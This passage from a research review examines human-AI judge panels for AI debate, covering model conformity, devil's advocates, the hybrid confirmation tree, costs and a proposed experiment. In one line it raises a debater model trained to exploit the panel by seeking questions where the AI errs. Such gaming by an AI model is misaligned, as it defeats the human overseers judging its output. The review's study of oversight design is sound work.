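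They then added one participant who gave the right answer. In classic experiments with people, one such ally made others much less likely to follow a wrong majority. But when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to another group, the model followed the wrong majority more often with the ally (21.4% of the time) than without one (16.7%). These figures are averages over three ways of dividing the groups (by colour label, by model family, and into people and AI), and the effect was smallest for people and AI. Still, the result suggests that a person who gives the right answer among models that are wrong may not always help.

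Letting the models reason before answering halved the basic rate of following a wrong majority to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups. The seven participants also gave only answers, with no arguments, so a person who could explain the error might do better, particularly with a model that reasons before replying.

### A model as devil's advocate

A model can also be the dissenter in a group of people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the model had instructions to identify the job applicant the group currently preferred, choose a rival, and argue for that rival in no more than 75 words without inventing facts. One reason to use a model in this role, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), is that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in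 which a model acting as devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under some conditions.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of unequal groups felt less isolated when a model also challenged the majority. But they described its effect on decisions as subtle, and some doubted it was worth the mental effort. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups, where a model led the discussion. People shared more of what they knew but did not make correct decisions more often.

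A judged debate already includes someone whose job is to object, so a devil's advocate on the panel might only repeat points the judges have read. The advocate could be more useful questioning an assumption both debaters share.

### Keeping the votes separate

If much of the risk comes from people and models influencing one another, a developer could collect their verdicts separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method of this kind called the hybrid confirmation tree:

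1. A person and an AI system judge the case without seeing each other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers compared the tree with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and false news. No group actually used the tree. The researchers calculated its results by combining people's unaided answers in every possible pair. The tree was more accurate than showing people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

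The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice accepted it 34% of the time, while an independent second person reached the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It would do worse on questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong, and a debater trained to exploit the panel would look for such questions.

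The tree always gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI model, so it improves on the model alone only if the two people, when they agree, are more likely to be right than the model. For someone who is right two thirds of the time, the odds of being right are 2 to 1. If two such people err independently and agree, the odds that they are right are 4 to 1, the same as for a model that is right 80% of the time. Less accurate people would make the panel worse than that model alone. To improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, each person must be right more than 75% of the time. The people in Carro and colleagues' three arms were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, so two of them would improve only on a model that is right less than about two thirds of the time.

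The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its lead over AI advice may come from the extra human judgement. Berger (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found that it uses 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people and can be at least as accurate, particularly when the AI is as good as the people or better.

### What the person knows that the models don't

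Adding a less accurate person can still help if that person is right where the models are wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model rated answers correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority of people. Where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human ratings for those cases and the model's for the rest was more accurate than using the model alone (p = .012). This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, because people don't review the cases where it is confident.

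*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) also found that mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, and *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found the same for medical diagnosis. People are individually less accurate than models, but their mistakes vary more.

Talking to a model can remove this advantage if the person mostly adopts the model's view. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on difficult diagnoses. They scored 75% with the usual reference tools, 82% when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the clinicians' scores with its help. Clinicians who see the AI's opinion first might anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point.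 This did no measurable harm in the study, but the AI was usually right.

Live discussion also takes time, because the people have to be online together and a model in training has to wait for them. Carro and colleagues paid people who judged debates alone £16.93 an hour, and Rahman and colleagues' judges took 11 minutes per debate. At that pay and speed, one verdict costs about £3.10 and three cost about £9.30. Getting three verdicts instead of one on 100,000 debates would add about £620,000, not counting any time spent on discussion. Developers could reduce the cost by asking for more verdicts only when the first person and the models disagree.

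### An experiment that would isolate the person's effect

No experiment so far separates the effect of a person's vote from the effect of their part in the discussion. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) comes close. It compares groups of three that include no models, one model or two models, with individual tests before and after a ten-minute discussion. But changing the mix of people and models also changes how many different views the group contains.

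A better test would show one person and two models the same debate and record each one's private verdict. The researchers would then assign the panel at random to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What happens before the final vote |
|---|---|
| Separate votes | Nobody sees anyone else's verdict |
| Live discussion | The person and the two models discuss the debate |
| Recorded discussion | The person reads a discussion from another panel with the same starting verdicts, but cannot reply |
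| Model substitute | A third model takes the person's place and starts from the person's verdict |

Comparing live discussion with separate votes would show whether discussion helps. Comparing it with recorded discussion would show whether the person needs to take part or can just read, and comparing it with a discussion where a model takes the person's place would show whether a human participant matters. In the recorded condition, the final vote would combine the person's verdict with those of the two models in the recording.

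The random assignment should come after the private verdicts, with each combination of right and wrong answers split equally across conditions. This would prevent the different starting points that made Carro and colleagues' groups hard to compare. The models should judge from their own knowledge, without assigned beliefs. On half the questions, the person or the substitute would receive a short, verified document that the two models had not seen. That would separate the value of outside knowledge from the value of having a person there.

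The experiment would have to be large. In the hybrid arm of Carro and colleagues' study, 15 of 105 people changed their answer during discussion. At that rate, the experiment would need about 900 people in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the person's final accuracy. Having each person judge several debates would reduce the number needed, though the same person's verdicts are not fully independent.

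The researchers should include plenty of questions that both models initially get wrong. With separate votes, the person always loses on these questions, but in a discussion they might persuade one of the models. The researchers should include just as many questions that both models initially get right, because a mistaken person could talk a model out of a correct answer.
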